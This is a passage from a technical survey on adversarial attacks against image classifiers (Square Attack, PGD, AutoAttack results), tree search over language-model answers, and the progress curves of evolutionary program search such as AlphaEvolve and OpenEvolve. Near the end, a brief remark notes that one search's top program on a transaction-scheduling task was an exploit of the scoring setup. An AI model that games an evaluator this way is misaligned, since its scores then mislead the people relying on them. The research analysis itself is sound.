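The square-root rule describes some real networks well, even though they aren't linear. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to worst-case changes. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that if the boundary between classes is flat enough, random noise must be roughly √d times as long as the shortest adversarial change to alter the label. If the attacker can choose the worst change within a random set of m dimensions, the factor falls to about √(d/m).

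They tested the second rule on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. When the attacker could use only 1% of the dimensions, the rule predicted a change ten times as long as the unrestricted one. The measured average was 10.4 times for both networks trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), 10.5 times for one trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), and 11 times for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes).

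The table of results goes no lower than 1% of the dimensions, so it doesn't directly test the factor of √d for a single random direction. For that case, the paper shows a cauliflower image that a network labels "artichoke" after each kind of change. The random noise is plainly visible, while noise chosen within ten random dimensions is much harder to see. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the theory to other kinds of noise, including sparse noise.

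Small adversarial changes are so rare among random ones that *RoMA* (2021) rules out plain random sampling for measuring their probability. *PRoA* (Zhang et al., 2022) describes earlier work that measured it with multilevel splitting, a staged method that engineers also use for rare failures.

### Attacks that see only the scores

Square Attack is a hill climb with one proposal per round. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes, each randomly brighter or darker by ε in each colour channel. In each round it picks a square at a random position, randomly resets the change there to plus or minus ε in each channel, and gets new scores from the classifier. It keeps the square only if the margin falls. The squares start at 5% of the image's area and shrink on a fixed schedule.

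Andriushchenko and colleagues compared it with other attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. These are the results for ResNet-50, a standard network without defences. The query counts include only successful attacks.

| Attack | How it searches | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | Estimates the gradient | 98.6% | 727 | 136 |
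| DFO-CMA | Evolves a population | 100.0% | 270 | 143 |
| SignHunter | Estimates the gradient's signs | 99.9% | 129 | 39 |
| Square Attack | Random search | 100.0% | 73 | 11 |

Inception v3 was harder to fool. Square Attack succeeded against it on 99.7% of images, using 197 queries on average, and Bandits succeeded on 96.6%, using 957.

The linear model can partly explain why a search among 150,528 numbers takes surprisingly few queries. Suppose the nearest error lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 and the attacker may change every number by 0.05. The search then needs a direction 0.2/0.05 = 4 standard deviations better than average. Independent sampling finds one in about 32,000 draws, while the stepwise search needs about π × 4², or 50, tries. An undefended network can be fooled by a change that has only a tiny share of the effect of following the gradient.

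Better proposals also reduce the number of queries needed. Replacing the squares with the same number of scattered pixels, and giving every number its own random sign, raised the average on ResNet-50 from 73 queries to 401. Networks of this type process an image through small square filters, so square changes disturb them more. The linear calculation assumed that the attacker had no such knowledge.

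On a third network, VGG-16, the median number of queries was one, so for at least half of the images on which the attack succeeded, the random stripes fooled the network without any iteration. A good distribution to draw from can therefore be as effective as a good search. The published comparison doesn't include the obvious baseline of drawing 10,000 striped patterns independently.

### More steps or more restarts

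On a curved boundary, the gradient changes as the image changes. The standard iterated attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a small gradient step, pulls the image back within the size limit if necessary, and computes a new gradient. A single-step attack uses only the gradient at the original image.

*Adversarial training*, which teaches a classifier on attacked images, provides indirect evidence that the extra steps matter. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared training against a single-step attack with training against ten-step PGD on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. It then tested both classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, accuracy was 22.68% after single-step training and 23.78% after ten-step training. At 32/255, the figures were 0.00%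 and 4.13%. Single-step training was therefore nearly as good at the smaller limit but useless at the larger one, where a modified training method in the same comparison still reached 3.46%.

More computation can also go into restarts, which are independent PGD runs from different random starting points. Andriushchenko and colleagues used ℓ2 changes to attack a network trained on MNIST to resist ℓ∞ changes. The network's gradients were misleading for this kind of attack, a problem known as gradient masking. The table shows the network's accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

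| ℓ2 limit | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | PGD, 100 runs | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

Using ten times as many restarts lowered accuracy by 8 to 28 percentage points. A single random search of up to 10,000 queries did far better than 100 gradient runs at every size. A gradient that points the wrong way is less useful than a plain score.

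Iterated attacks could also fail. At a limit of 2.5, SignHunter left the same network with 94.9% accuracy because it searched only the corners of a smaller box inside the allowed region.

Enough restarts of a weaker attack can sometimes match one run of a stronger attack. On another defended MNIST network, one PGD run left accuracy at 62.4%, while 10,000 runs reduced it to 4.1%. One run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries reduced it to 6.1%.

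### Robust accuracy in 2026

Those experiments are several years old, and adversarial training has since made classifiers much harder to fool within small limits. The usual measure is robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as four main attacks: three that use gradients, and Square Attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, collects the results. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the most robust model on each of its tracks:

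| Images | ℓ∞ limit | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On ImageNet, the attacks still fool the best defended model on about one in five of the images it classifies correctly when they are unaltered. Square Attack fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on virtually every image, but it was allowed changes about three times as large, so comparing the two results doesn't give an exact measure of the defence's benefit. The defended model is also 12.2 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best undefended model.

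The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so these results may not be the best available. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains on all three sets of images.

Stronger attacks now make less difference to measured accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four adversarially trained ImageNet models with perturbations limited to 4/255. The best of them, Swin-L, had 63.9% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and 62.3% under AutoAttack. The largest difference between the two attacks on any of the four models was 4.3 points. Within this small limit, there seem to be few errors left for a stronger search to find.

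But Reznik and colleagues found many errors by adjusting 130 numbers that control an image generator. Their evolutionary search tested 22 images per generation for up to 500 generations to find pictures that one robust classifier confidently put in one class and a second robust classifier put in another. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a share of the resulting 1,008 pictures.

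Each classifier agreed with people about half the time on the pictures made so that it would disagree with another model. The design guarantees that average, since the two models always disagree and exactly one of them can match a person's choice. The results for 17 other robust models, which weren't used to make the pictures, are more informative. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Training models to resist small pixel changes evidently didn't remove the errors that a search through generated images can find.

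### Do noise and search find the same errors?

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples need no special explanation, because a classifier that makes even a few mistakes on noisy images should also misclassify some images very close to the clean originals.

Their argument starts with a linear classifier and noise that adds a normal random amount, with standard deviation σ, to each number in the image. If a share μ of noisy images cause errors, the distance to the nearest error is

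distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share μ of the curve below it. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23. The formula doesn't contain the number of dimensions, but the length of typical noise, σ√d, does. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the noise has a length of about 5.54, which is 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

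Ford and colleagues found that several real networks roughly followed this formula. On one ImageNet picture of a panda, noise with a length of about 31.4 led the network to classify it as a "miniature poodle" once in 1,000 tries. The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so the nearest error may be much closer than the rate of one kind of error under noise suggests.

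They also used a theorem that doesn't assume a linear classifier. If a share μ of noisy images cause errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A classifier can raise this limit only by making fewer mistakes in noise. Adversarial training reduced errors in noise on CIFAR-10, and training on noisy images gave some protection against attacks. However, an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks better without making fewer errors in noise.

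In *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022), Kindermans and Staats reported a compatible result on an artificial image task. Ordinary test errors lay close to the true boundary between classes, while adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere. Restricting attacks to the kind of images the task could produce removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with noise had a similar effect.

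The errors share a cause, but they aren't equally easy to find. In Ford and colleagues' linear example, random noise with a length of 5.54 is expected to cause one error in 100 draws. If the noise is ten times weaker, only about one draw in 10^119 causes an error. By the earlier calculation, small random steps with the same total length as the weaker noise would need about 2,000 tries, and an attacker with the gradient would need one step. Random sampling can therefore find errors when the limit on size is generous, but under a tight limit, only a search that accumulates small gains, or one that starts with the gradient, has a realistic chance of finding the errors that remain.

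## How tree search spends its budget

The attacks on image classifiers changed a complete image and then scored it. A tree search selects among unfinished answers, so it can drop a bad beginning before generating the rest. But its score for that beginning can't account for how the answer ends.

### Partial answers and beam search

A tree search expands a partial answer, such as an unfinished packing or the first half of a proof, by generating several possible next pieces. It then scores the results and chooses which partial answer to expand next. Some versions also back up each new score, using it to update the scores of the earlier partial answers that led to it.

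A partial answer is usually scored by its value, which *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines as the average final score when the base model finishes the answer from that point. A system could estimate this by finishing the answer many times, but that would use up the computation the search is supposed to save. Most systems train a network to predict it instead.

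Beam search is the simplest method that keeps several partial answers going. With a beam of three and four continuations of each, it works like this:

1. Generate 12 openings and keep the three with the highest estimated values.
2. Generate four continuations of each, which gives 12 longer partial answers.
3. Keep the best three of the 12, even if they all continue the same opening.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers are complete, then return the best one.

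For answers with eight pieces, this generates 96 pieces, or as much text as 12 complete answers. Beam search doesn't use later results to update the scores of earlier steps, and it never returns to a partial answer it has dropped.

A search that will go on selecting should consider the spread of final scores as well as their average. Suppose the completions of one opening average 5 points with a standard deviation of 1, and those of another average 4 points with a standard deviation of 3. If the search draws four completions of an opening and keeps the best, it will get about 6.0 points on average from the first opening and 7.1 from the second.

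### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree in memory and can go back to any branch. It is called "Monte Carlo" because early versions estimated a position's value by playing random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google DeepMind (2017) trained entirely on games against itself, replaces the random games with a neural network. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.

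Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe one simulation in the search roughly as follows:

1. **Select.** Start at the current position and follow the most promising move at each step until reaching a position that isn't yet in the tree.
2. **Expand and evaluate.** Add that position and run the network on it once.
3. **Back up.** Add one to the visit count of every move on the path, and update each move's average value to include the new estimate.

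At each step the search selects the move with the highest total of

Q + C · P/(1 + N),

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is its number of visits, and C is the same for every move from that position. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks with every visit.

Take C = 5 and two moves. Move A has an average value of 0.60 after 30 visits and a network probability of 0.5, so its total is 0.68. Move B has an average of only 0.50, but after two visits and with a probability of 0.3 its total is 1.00, so the search tries B. If B's average stays at 0.50, its total falls to 0.67 after six more visits, and the search goes back to A. (In the real program C also changes slowly as visits accumulate.)

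After many simulations, the program chooses its move according to the visit counts. This gives some protection against lucky estimates, because a move overrated by its first evaluation gets more visits, which usually pull its average back down.

### Eight selections for the price of four answers

A beam of one gives blockwise best-of-n, which is the easiest tree search to analyse. Suppose an answer has eight blocks of equal length. The search draws four versions of the first block, keeps the one with the highest estimated value, then draws four versions of the next block to follow it, and repeats this until the answer is complete. It generates 32 blocks, about as many tokens as four complete answers.

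By the usual best-of-n formula, each choice among four adds at most 0.64 nats, so eight choices can add up to 5.1 nats. A single best-of-n needs about 440 complete answers to reach that, which takes 110 times as many tokens. Each choice can make a given kind of block up to four times as likely, so over eight blocks the factor can reach 4^8, or 65,536, compared with at most four for a single choice among four complete answers.

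*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that the 5.1 nats are an upper bound for any way of scoring partial answers.

Even with perfect scoring, equal KL divergence doesn't mean an equal score. Suppose the final score is the sum of eight independent, normally distributed contributions, one from each block, and the evaluator sees each contribution exactly. The best of four draws averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the eight choices together gain 8.2 times one block's standard deviation. The standard deviation of a complete answer's score is √8, or about 2.8, times one block's, so the search gains 2.9 standard deviations of the complete-answer score. Best-of-n would need about 330 answers to match that, fewer than the 440 calculated from the KL bound. Best-of-four on complete answers gains 1.03 standard deviations.

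If the estimates are imperfect, the gain is proportional to their correlation with the true contributions. At a correlation of 0.35, the blockwise search does no better than best-of-four with a perfect evaluator of complete answers. Below that, selecting among finished answers works better.

Some unfinished work is hard to evaluate. Half a program may not run, and a proof can look sound until the step that fails. In the circle problem, a partial packing is easier to score because it already has a sum of radii, but a high sum can mislead because 20 large circles may leave no room for the last six.

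### What the blockwise experiments found

Mudgal and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, PaLM 2-XXS, with three goals. The first was to write longer replies, so there was no doubt about what the evaluator measured. Blockwise selection with six candidates per block produced replies about as long as those from best-of-50, using roughly an eighth of the tokens. The paper's KL figures for the two methods also matched, but both came from the upper-bound formulas, so they can't be used to test whether the bound is tight.

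That result depended on how the team trained the value network. They trained one version to predict the final length directly from finished replies, and the other to match, at each token, its own average prediction one token later. The first version's predictions were much noisier, and blockwise selection with it fell well short of best-of-n.

For the other two goals, more helpful and harmless replies and better summaries, a larger model judged the results. Blockwise selection beat several methods that retrain the generating model, but it didn't match best-of-n at the same KL divergence. Given two replies, the value networks picked the one people had preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that scored complete replies. Smaller blocks, which mean more rounds of selection, generally gave worse results at the same KL divergence.

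In one experiment, Mudgal and colleagues started from a model already trained on people's preferences and drew four candidates either per block or per complete reply, so both methods used about the same number of tokens. The two methods did equally well on helpfulness. The large saving in tokens seen for length, which is easy to predict from a partial reply, disappeared for helpfulness, which is hard to predict.

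*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clearer advantage. Its evaluator combines several rewards, and the search is designed to raise the worst of them. On 1,024 prompts, choosing among four candidates every 16 tokens gave a higher worst-case reward than best-of-16 on whole replies of 256 tokens, and it generated a quarter as many tokens. With 16 blocks, the KL bound is 10.2 nats, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. The comparison uses the same reward that the search was designed to raise, so it is evidence of stronger selection pressure but doesn't show whether people would prefer the replies.

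### Search in board games

The oldest large measurements of tree search come from board games. They usually report strength in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo Zero's rating at 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. When it played the move to which its network assigned the highest probability, without search, its rating was 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of the earlier version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search.

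The standard Elo formula turns the gap of 2,130 points into odds of about 200,000 to 1. Nobody played enough games to check these odds directly, and ratings this far apart depend on results against players in between. The gap understates what search contributed. During training, the network learned to imitate the moves its own searches had chosen, so even the version without search benefited from earlier searches.

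*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength grows with the size of the search tree. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, using searches of 64 positions during training. He then tested some of them on a 9 × 9 board with trees of 1 to 512 positions. As *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) points out, any differences between tree sizes therefore come from search during play. Strength followed an S-shaped curve, rising steeply and then flattening near perfect play.

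Jones also found that computation in training and computation in search could substitute for each other. Ten times as much in training made up for about 15 times less in search, down to a search tree with only one position.

Jones found that a player with twice its opponent's training computation won about two games in three. The odds are the same in a toy model that Paul Christiano pointed out to him, where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins. Jones says the match may be a coincidence. The toy model is independent sampling, in which ten times as many draws give odds of ten to one, or 400 Elo points. Jones measured 500 points for ten times as much training. By his estimate, that increase in training has the same effect as 15 times as much search, so ten times as much search adds about 425 points.

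Measured by games won, search in Hex improved at nearly the rate of independent draws. Each position in the tree was much more useful than a random move, but the returns were still logarithmic. AlphaGo Zero may have done better. At its training speed of 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, it would run about 20,000 in five seconds. The toy model predicts a gain of 1,700 points from that many simulations, compared with the actual gain of 2,130. The program in the final test had a larger and probably slower network, so it may have run fewer simulations, which would make the difference bigger.

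Results for Hex on a 13 × 13 board in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) give an idea of how much the guide matters. A trained network with search won between 81.1% and 99.6% of games against the same network without search, but it lost every game to a search guided by human-readable rules. Those rules also won every game against the network when neither side searched. Search helped the network, but when both sides searched, it didn't make up for the network being a weaker guide.

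### Trees of language-model answers

In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on competition mathematics, using a network trained to score each step of a solution. Beam search was clearly better at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up worse than best-of-n. The models are now old, but the pattern is still relevant.

Later systems often make every point in the tree a complete answer that a program can test. In *Wider or Deeper?*, Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025) built such a search for programming problems. At each point, the search either samples a new answer or has the model revise an existing one using its test results. It can therefore behave like independent sampling, a single chain of revisions, or anything in between.

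Standard Monte Carlo tree search fixes the number of branches at each point, for example at five. Misaki and colleagues argue that this wastes a language model's main strength, which is that it can always give a different answer to the same prompt. Their search uses Thompson sampling to choose between generating a new answer and revising an existing one. It keeps a probability distribution over the score each option would produce, draws one random score from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with few results has a wide distribution, so the search sometimes chooses it even when its average is low.

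One version of the search rarely goes deep, because to reach depth d it has to choose revision over a new answer d times in a row. If it chose revision half the time, only one answer in 32 would reach a depth of five revisions. It therefore spends most of its budget on width and goes deeper only where the scores justify it.

Misaki and colleagues ran the search on a set of programming contest problems using only the public tests, then judged the chosen program on hidden tests. They gave each method the same number of model calls, up to 128 for GPT-4o and 512 for DeepSeek-V3. With GPT-4o, the adaptive search scored highest at most budgets. With DeepSeek-V3, all the methods performed similarly up to 64 calls. Beyond that, two of the three adaptive versions clearly outperformed independent sampling and standard tree search. But the adaptive search probably used more tokens per call than independent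 sampling, because its requests for revisions include earlier answers and their test results.

In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared their own search method with majority voting and Monte Carlo tree search, using the same computation per problem. Their method can extend one candidate or merge parts of two. It also splits the task into smaller goals and scores each candidate by how many it meets. Majority voting draws independent answers and returns the most common one. In the Monte Carlo tree search, the answering model also scored the steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by three sizes of the open model Qwen3.

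| Problems and model | One attempt | Majority vote | Monte Carlo tree search | Bidirectional search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics, 4B | 15.6 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| AIME mathematics, 8B | 13.9 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| AIME mathematics, 14B | 33.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 49.4 |
| Programming, 4B | 26.3 | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.9 |
| Programming, 8B | 24.9 | 26.3 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| Programming, 14B | 28.3 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 37.1 |

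In mathematics, the extra structure of ordinary tree search gave it no overall advantage over voting. It scored higher with one model, the same with another and lower with the largest. The differences are small, since 3.4 points is about two of the 60 problems in two years of AIME. In programming, tree search beat voting with all three models. Voting may be a weak baseline there, because correct programs are rarely identical, while correct answers to an AIME problem are the same number. The comparison doesn't include best-of-n with a good evaluator, which would be a harder test.

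### When the value estimate is wrong

At every choice, tree search favours partial answers with high estimates, including those whose estimates are too high. Purely random errors slow the search but don't reverse it. In the eight-block example, if errors vary as much as the true contributions do, the correlation between estimated and true contributions is 0.71, and the search still gains 2.1 standard deviations.

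Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose 5% of blocks contain a mistake that the value network scores above everything else, and one such mistake ruins the answer. The search then picks a block with this mistake whenever one is among the candidates, and adding candidates makes that more likely.

| Candidates per block | Answers without the mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 66% |
| 4 | 19% |
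| 16 | 0.1% |

Real value networks are rarely this bad, but Snell and colleagues measured a milder form of the same effect. On the easiest problems, where the base model already did well, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only a step or two long. On harder problems, beam search still beat best-of-n, presumably because good steps were so rare that even a flawed value network helped.

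The invented example partly supports the usual reply, which is that the evaluator is at fault and that checking real outcomes or training a better value network removes the problem. Four independent answers would include a sound one 98.7% of the time, so a program that could recognise the mistake in finished answers could almost always pick out a sound one. Adding the same check to the end of the blockwise search would keep it from returning answers with the mistake. But with four candidates per block, the search would still need about five complete runs to produce a sound answer, because the faulty estimates would keep steering it towards the mistake.

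The outcomes therefore have to change the estimates too. In AlphaGo Zero, the rules of Go determine who won each training game, and the network learns from the result. If a search exploits an error in the network and loses, that game helps to correct the error. If a value network is trained only on the base model's ordinary answers, its training data leaves out the unusual ones that a strong search finds.

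The language-model results are consistent with the reply but don't settle it. Misaki and colleagues scored programs by running them, and with DeepSeek-V3 their search took the lead at the larger budgets, where beam search had lost its lead. Xu and colleagues had the model write small programs to check its mathematics, and with the largest model their search solved more AIME problems than either voting or ordinary tree search. However, both systems also changed how the search makes new candidates, so better checking may not explain all of the gain. Xu and colleagues also used search to find training examples for logic puzzles. When they removed the smaller goals from that search but kept the merging of candidates, the trained model did about as well as one trained without the search, or worse.

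Running a candidate also doesn't guarantee a reliable score. In one of three machine-learning contests that Misaki and colleagues tried, a version of their search finished slightly behind independent sampling on the hidden test data, even though it chose its entry by actual performance on a validation set. For a goal such as helpfulness, there is no program to run, so the search must rely on a learned judge at every block.

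## Progress curves of language-model program search

Evolutionary program search keeps only complete programs, which an evaluator can run, so it doesn't have to estimate the value of unfinished answers as tree search often does. Researchers usually plot its progress as the best score so far against the number of rounds. These curves tend to rise in jumps with long flat stretches between them, rather than climbing steadily as they would if every round added a similar gain. Several processes can produce this stepped shape.

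### One round of the search

Google DeepMind's FunSearch set the pattern that most later systems follow. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it on the cap set problem. The task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each axis, with no three points in a line. A fixed part of the program adds points one at a time, and the language model writes only a short function that decides which point comes next. One round works like this:

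1. **Choose an island.** The system picks one of the archive's separately evolving islands at random.
2. **Choose two parents.** It draws two programs from that island, favouring high scores and short code.
3. **Prompt the model.** The prompt shows the weaker function as version 0 and the stronger one as version 1, then gives an empty heading for version 2. The model fills it in.
4. **Run and score.** The evaluator runs the new program and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or returns something invalid.
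5. **Store.** A valid program joins the island its parents came from.

Every four hours, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

The choice of parents sets the selection pressure. FunSearch groups programs that score the same on every test input, and the probability that it picks a group with overall score s is proportional to e^(s/T). At T = 1, a group with a two-point lead is 7.4 times as likely to supply a parent. T falls as programs are added to the island and periodically returns to its starting value, so selection gets stricter and then loosens again.

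FunSearch's results took on the order of a million samples. In eight dimensions, only four of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. At that rate, about 24 runs give an even chance of at least one success, and about 100 give a 95% chance.

AlphaEvolve, the successor, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, and thousands of samples are typically enough. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it uses a fast model, Gemini Flash, to try many ideas and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, for more insightful suggestions.

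OpenEvolve is an open-source version of the same loop. Its archive resembles that of MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into a grid by their features and keeps the best in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as example features. A long program then competes mainly with other long programs, which gives an unusual design time to improve. In 44 OpenEvolve runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, 100 rounds used an average of 115 model calls, 1.9 million prompt tokens and 480,000 output tokens. OpenEvolve accepted every program it recorded, while GEPA, another open system, accepted only 429 of 2,137. The same number of rounds can therefore involve very different amounts of selection.

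### How to read a best-so-far curve

A best-so-far curve can never fall, so it rises even when the proposals aren't getting better. Suppose every proposal is an independent draw from the same source, with no ties. The draw in round t has a 1/t chance of being the best so far, so 100 rounds produce 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, new records on average. About three of them come in the first ten rounds and 0.7 in the last fifty. Best-of-n sampling therefore tends to produce a few early jumps followed by long flat stretches.

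For the same reason, a flat stretch is weak evidence that the search has reached a ceiling. If the rounds are independent draws, a 200-round run has a 40/200, or 20%, chance of finding its best result in the first 40 rounds and staying flat for the remaining 160.

The time of the last improvement is more informative. If draws are independent, the best program is equally likely to appear in any round, so the median run finds it halfway through. If improvements accumulate steadily, it would almost always appear near the end. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the median run reached its best score after 75% of its rounds on mathematical tasks and after 49% on programming contests. The mathematical result falls between the two predictions, and the contest result matches independent draws. However, a search that improves quickly and then gets stuck would also reach its best score early, so the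 contest runs may still have gained something from iteration.

Averaging many runs can make jumps look like steady progress. After 1,000 evaluations in the trading experiment by Siper and colleagues, 36 searches with their best-calibrated model had reached an average score of 1.44 on the data used for selection. The curve of average scores had a mean height of 0.75, close to the 0.72 of a straight line from zero to 1.44. But 36 runs that each made one large jump at a random time would also average out to nearly a straight line.

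### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved it on several. For most constructions, the researchers used a "search mode" in which each evolved program is itself a search procedure. The program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far, and is scored on the best construction it finds.

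Gains can therefore accumulate in both the code and the construction. One model call can start a search through millions of constructions, so a single jump on the curve may combine many smaller improvements. Programs that search broadly tend to do well early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments do well later.

An early plateau in a search can be misleading. In one math problem, the goal is to find a function that, when combined with itself by convolution, comes as close as possible to a flat-topped block. A perfect block would score 1, and the best known score was 0.88922 until a quick experiment with AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962. Two mathematicians then reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods, which prompted the AlphaEvolve team to run its search for longer. After a few hours AlphaEvolve also found that gradients worked well, and several hours later it reached 0.961. This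 was 0.065 above the quick experiment's score, a gain about nine times as large as the first. Some of it may have come from using a more detailed function, with 50,000 steps. *CURIO* (2026), a system that keeps training its model during the search, now sets a target of 0.97 on this problem.

Records on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where lower scores are better, also improved unevenly. AlphaEvolve lowered the record from 0.380927 to 0.380924, a gain of three millionths. A later table of records in the search logs of *EvoDuet* (2026) lists an improvement from 0.380876 to 0.380871. The record had therefore fallen by 48 millionths between these two improvements, after AlphaEvolve's result had made the problem look nearly exhausted. Mathematicians have proved that no score can be below 0.379005, so the record can fall by at most another 0.0019.

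Some jumps followed hints from people. On a problem about sets of whole numbers and their differences, AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record of 2.6571 until the researchers gave it code for a known construction. It then reached 2.6390, where lower is again better. On another problem, it made a large improvement as soon as it was told that a better construction existed. We can't infer much from either gain about what more rounds would have achieved without the hint.

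The choice of horizontal axis also affects which setup looks better. With 20 parallel threads instead of two, AlphaEvolve beat an earlier record sooner but used more model calls in total. On the same problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but each token cost 15 to 30 times less. If the calls were equally long, the cheap model was about 7 to 15 times cheaper overall. It would look worse on a curve plotted against rounds but much better on one plotted against cost.

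### Forty runs of 200 rounds

A single curve can't show how much runs differ. Oved and colleagues therefore used GPT-5 mini to run three strategies 40 times each on five tasks, producing 120,000 programs in all. The strategies were OpenEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its rule for selecting programs; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes. For every number of runs and rounds, they calculated the expected best score by averaging over all groups of that many runs from the 40.

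The table shows the best split for each of three tasks, written as runs × rounds. PRISM involves scheduling requests to language models, and Cloudcast involves planning cheap data broadcasts.

| Task and budget | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, about 800 programs | 4 × 196 | 36 × 22 | 7 × 115 |
| PRISM, up to 8,000 | 32 × 60 | 32 × 171 | 40 × 136 |
| Cloudcast, about 800 | 6 × 134 | 5 × 162 | 7 × 114 |
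| Cloudcast, up to 8,000 | 40 × 134 | 40 × 158 | 40 × 83 |
| Transactions, about 800 | 4 × 198 | 13 × 60 | 19 × 40 |
| Transactions, up to 8,000 | 40 × 158 | 40 × 159 | 38 × 40 |

With 800 programs, six of the nine best splits used more than 100 rounds per run. The contrast was sharpest on PRISM, where EvoX did best with a few long runs and OpenEvolve with many short ones. The difference matters little in practice, because OpenEvolve's average full run scored 26.240 and its best scored 26.256, less than 0.1% higher.

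Oved and colleagues conclude from the full-budget results that added depth often stops helping early, with EvoX peaking at 60 rounds on PRISM and AdaEvolve at 40 on transaction scheduling. Since a best-so-far score can't fall, each peak is the round by which the search had essentially reached its final best score. The nine peaks average 122 rounds. Independent draws would give an average of about 100 and steady accumulation nearly 200, so the timing looks much more like a series of lucky finds than steady progress. The 40-round figure is a special case because AdaEvolve's top program on that task was the scheduling exploit.

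The next table gives the average score of a single run, then the best score from all 40 runs. The Heilbronn task is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 26.254 → 26.256 | 26.240 → 26.256 | 26.285 → 26.788 |
| Cloudcast (thousandths) | 1.19 → 1.82 | 1.33 → 1.52 | 1.50 → 1.59 |
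| Transactions | 4,255 → 4,386 | 4,229 → 4,973 | 4,766 → 21,277 |
| Circle packing | 2.6141 → 2.6360 | 2.5472 → 2.6234 | 2.6137 → 2.6358 |
| Heilbronn (hundredths) | 2.955 → 3.523 | 2.931 → 3.388 | 3.039 → 3.498 |

EvoX was the worst strategy on Cloudcast with one run and the best with 40. It also overtook AdaEvolve on Heilbronn. On circle packing, OpenEvolve's average run was barely better than the simple hand-made packing of 2.541, though its best run came fairly close to the record.

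PRISM has the clearest example of a plateau that looks like the maximum score but isn't. EvoX and OpenEvolve both stopped at 26.256 after 8,000 programs each, while AdaEvolve reached 26.788. AdaEvolve's average was 26.285, which is what one would expect if about two of its 40 runs reached the higher score and the rest stopped near 26.256.

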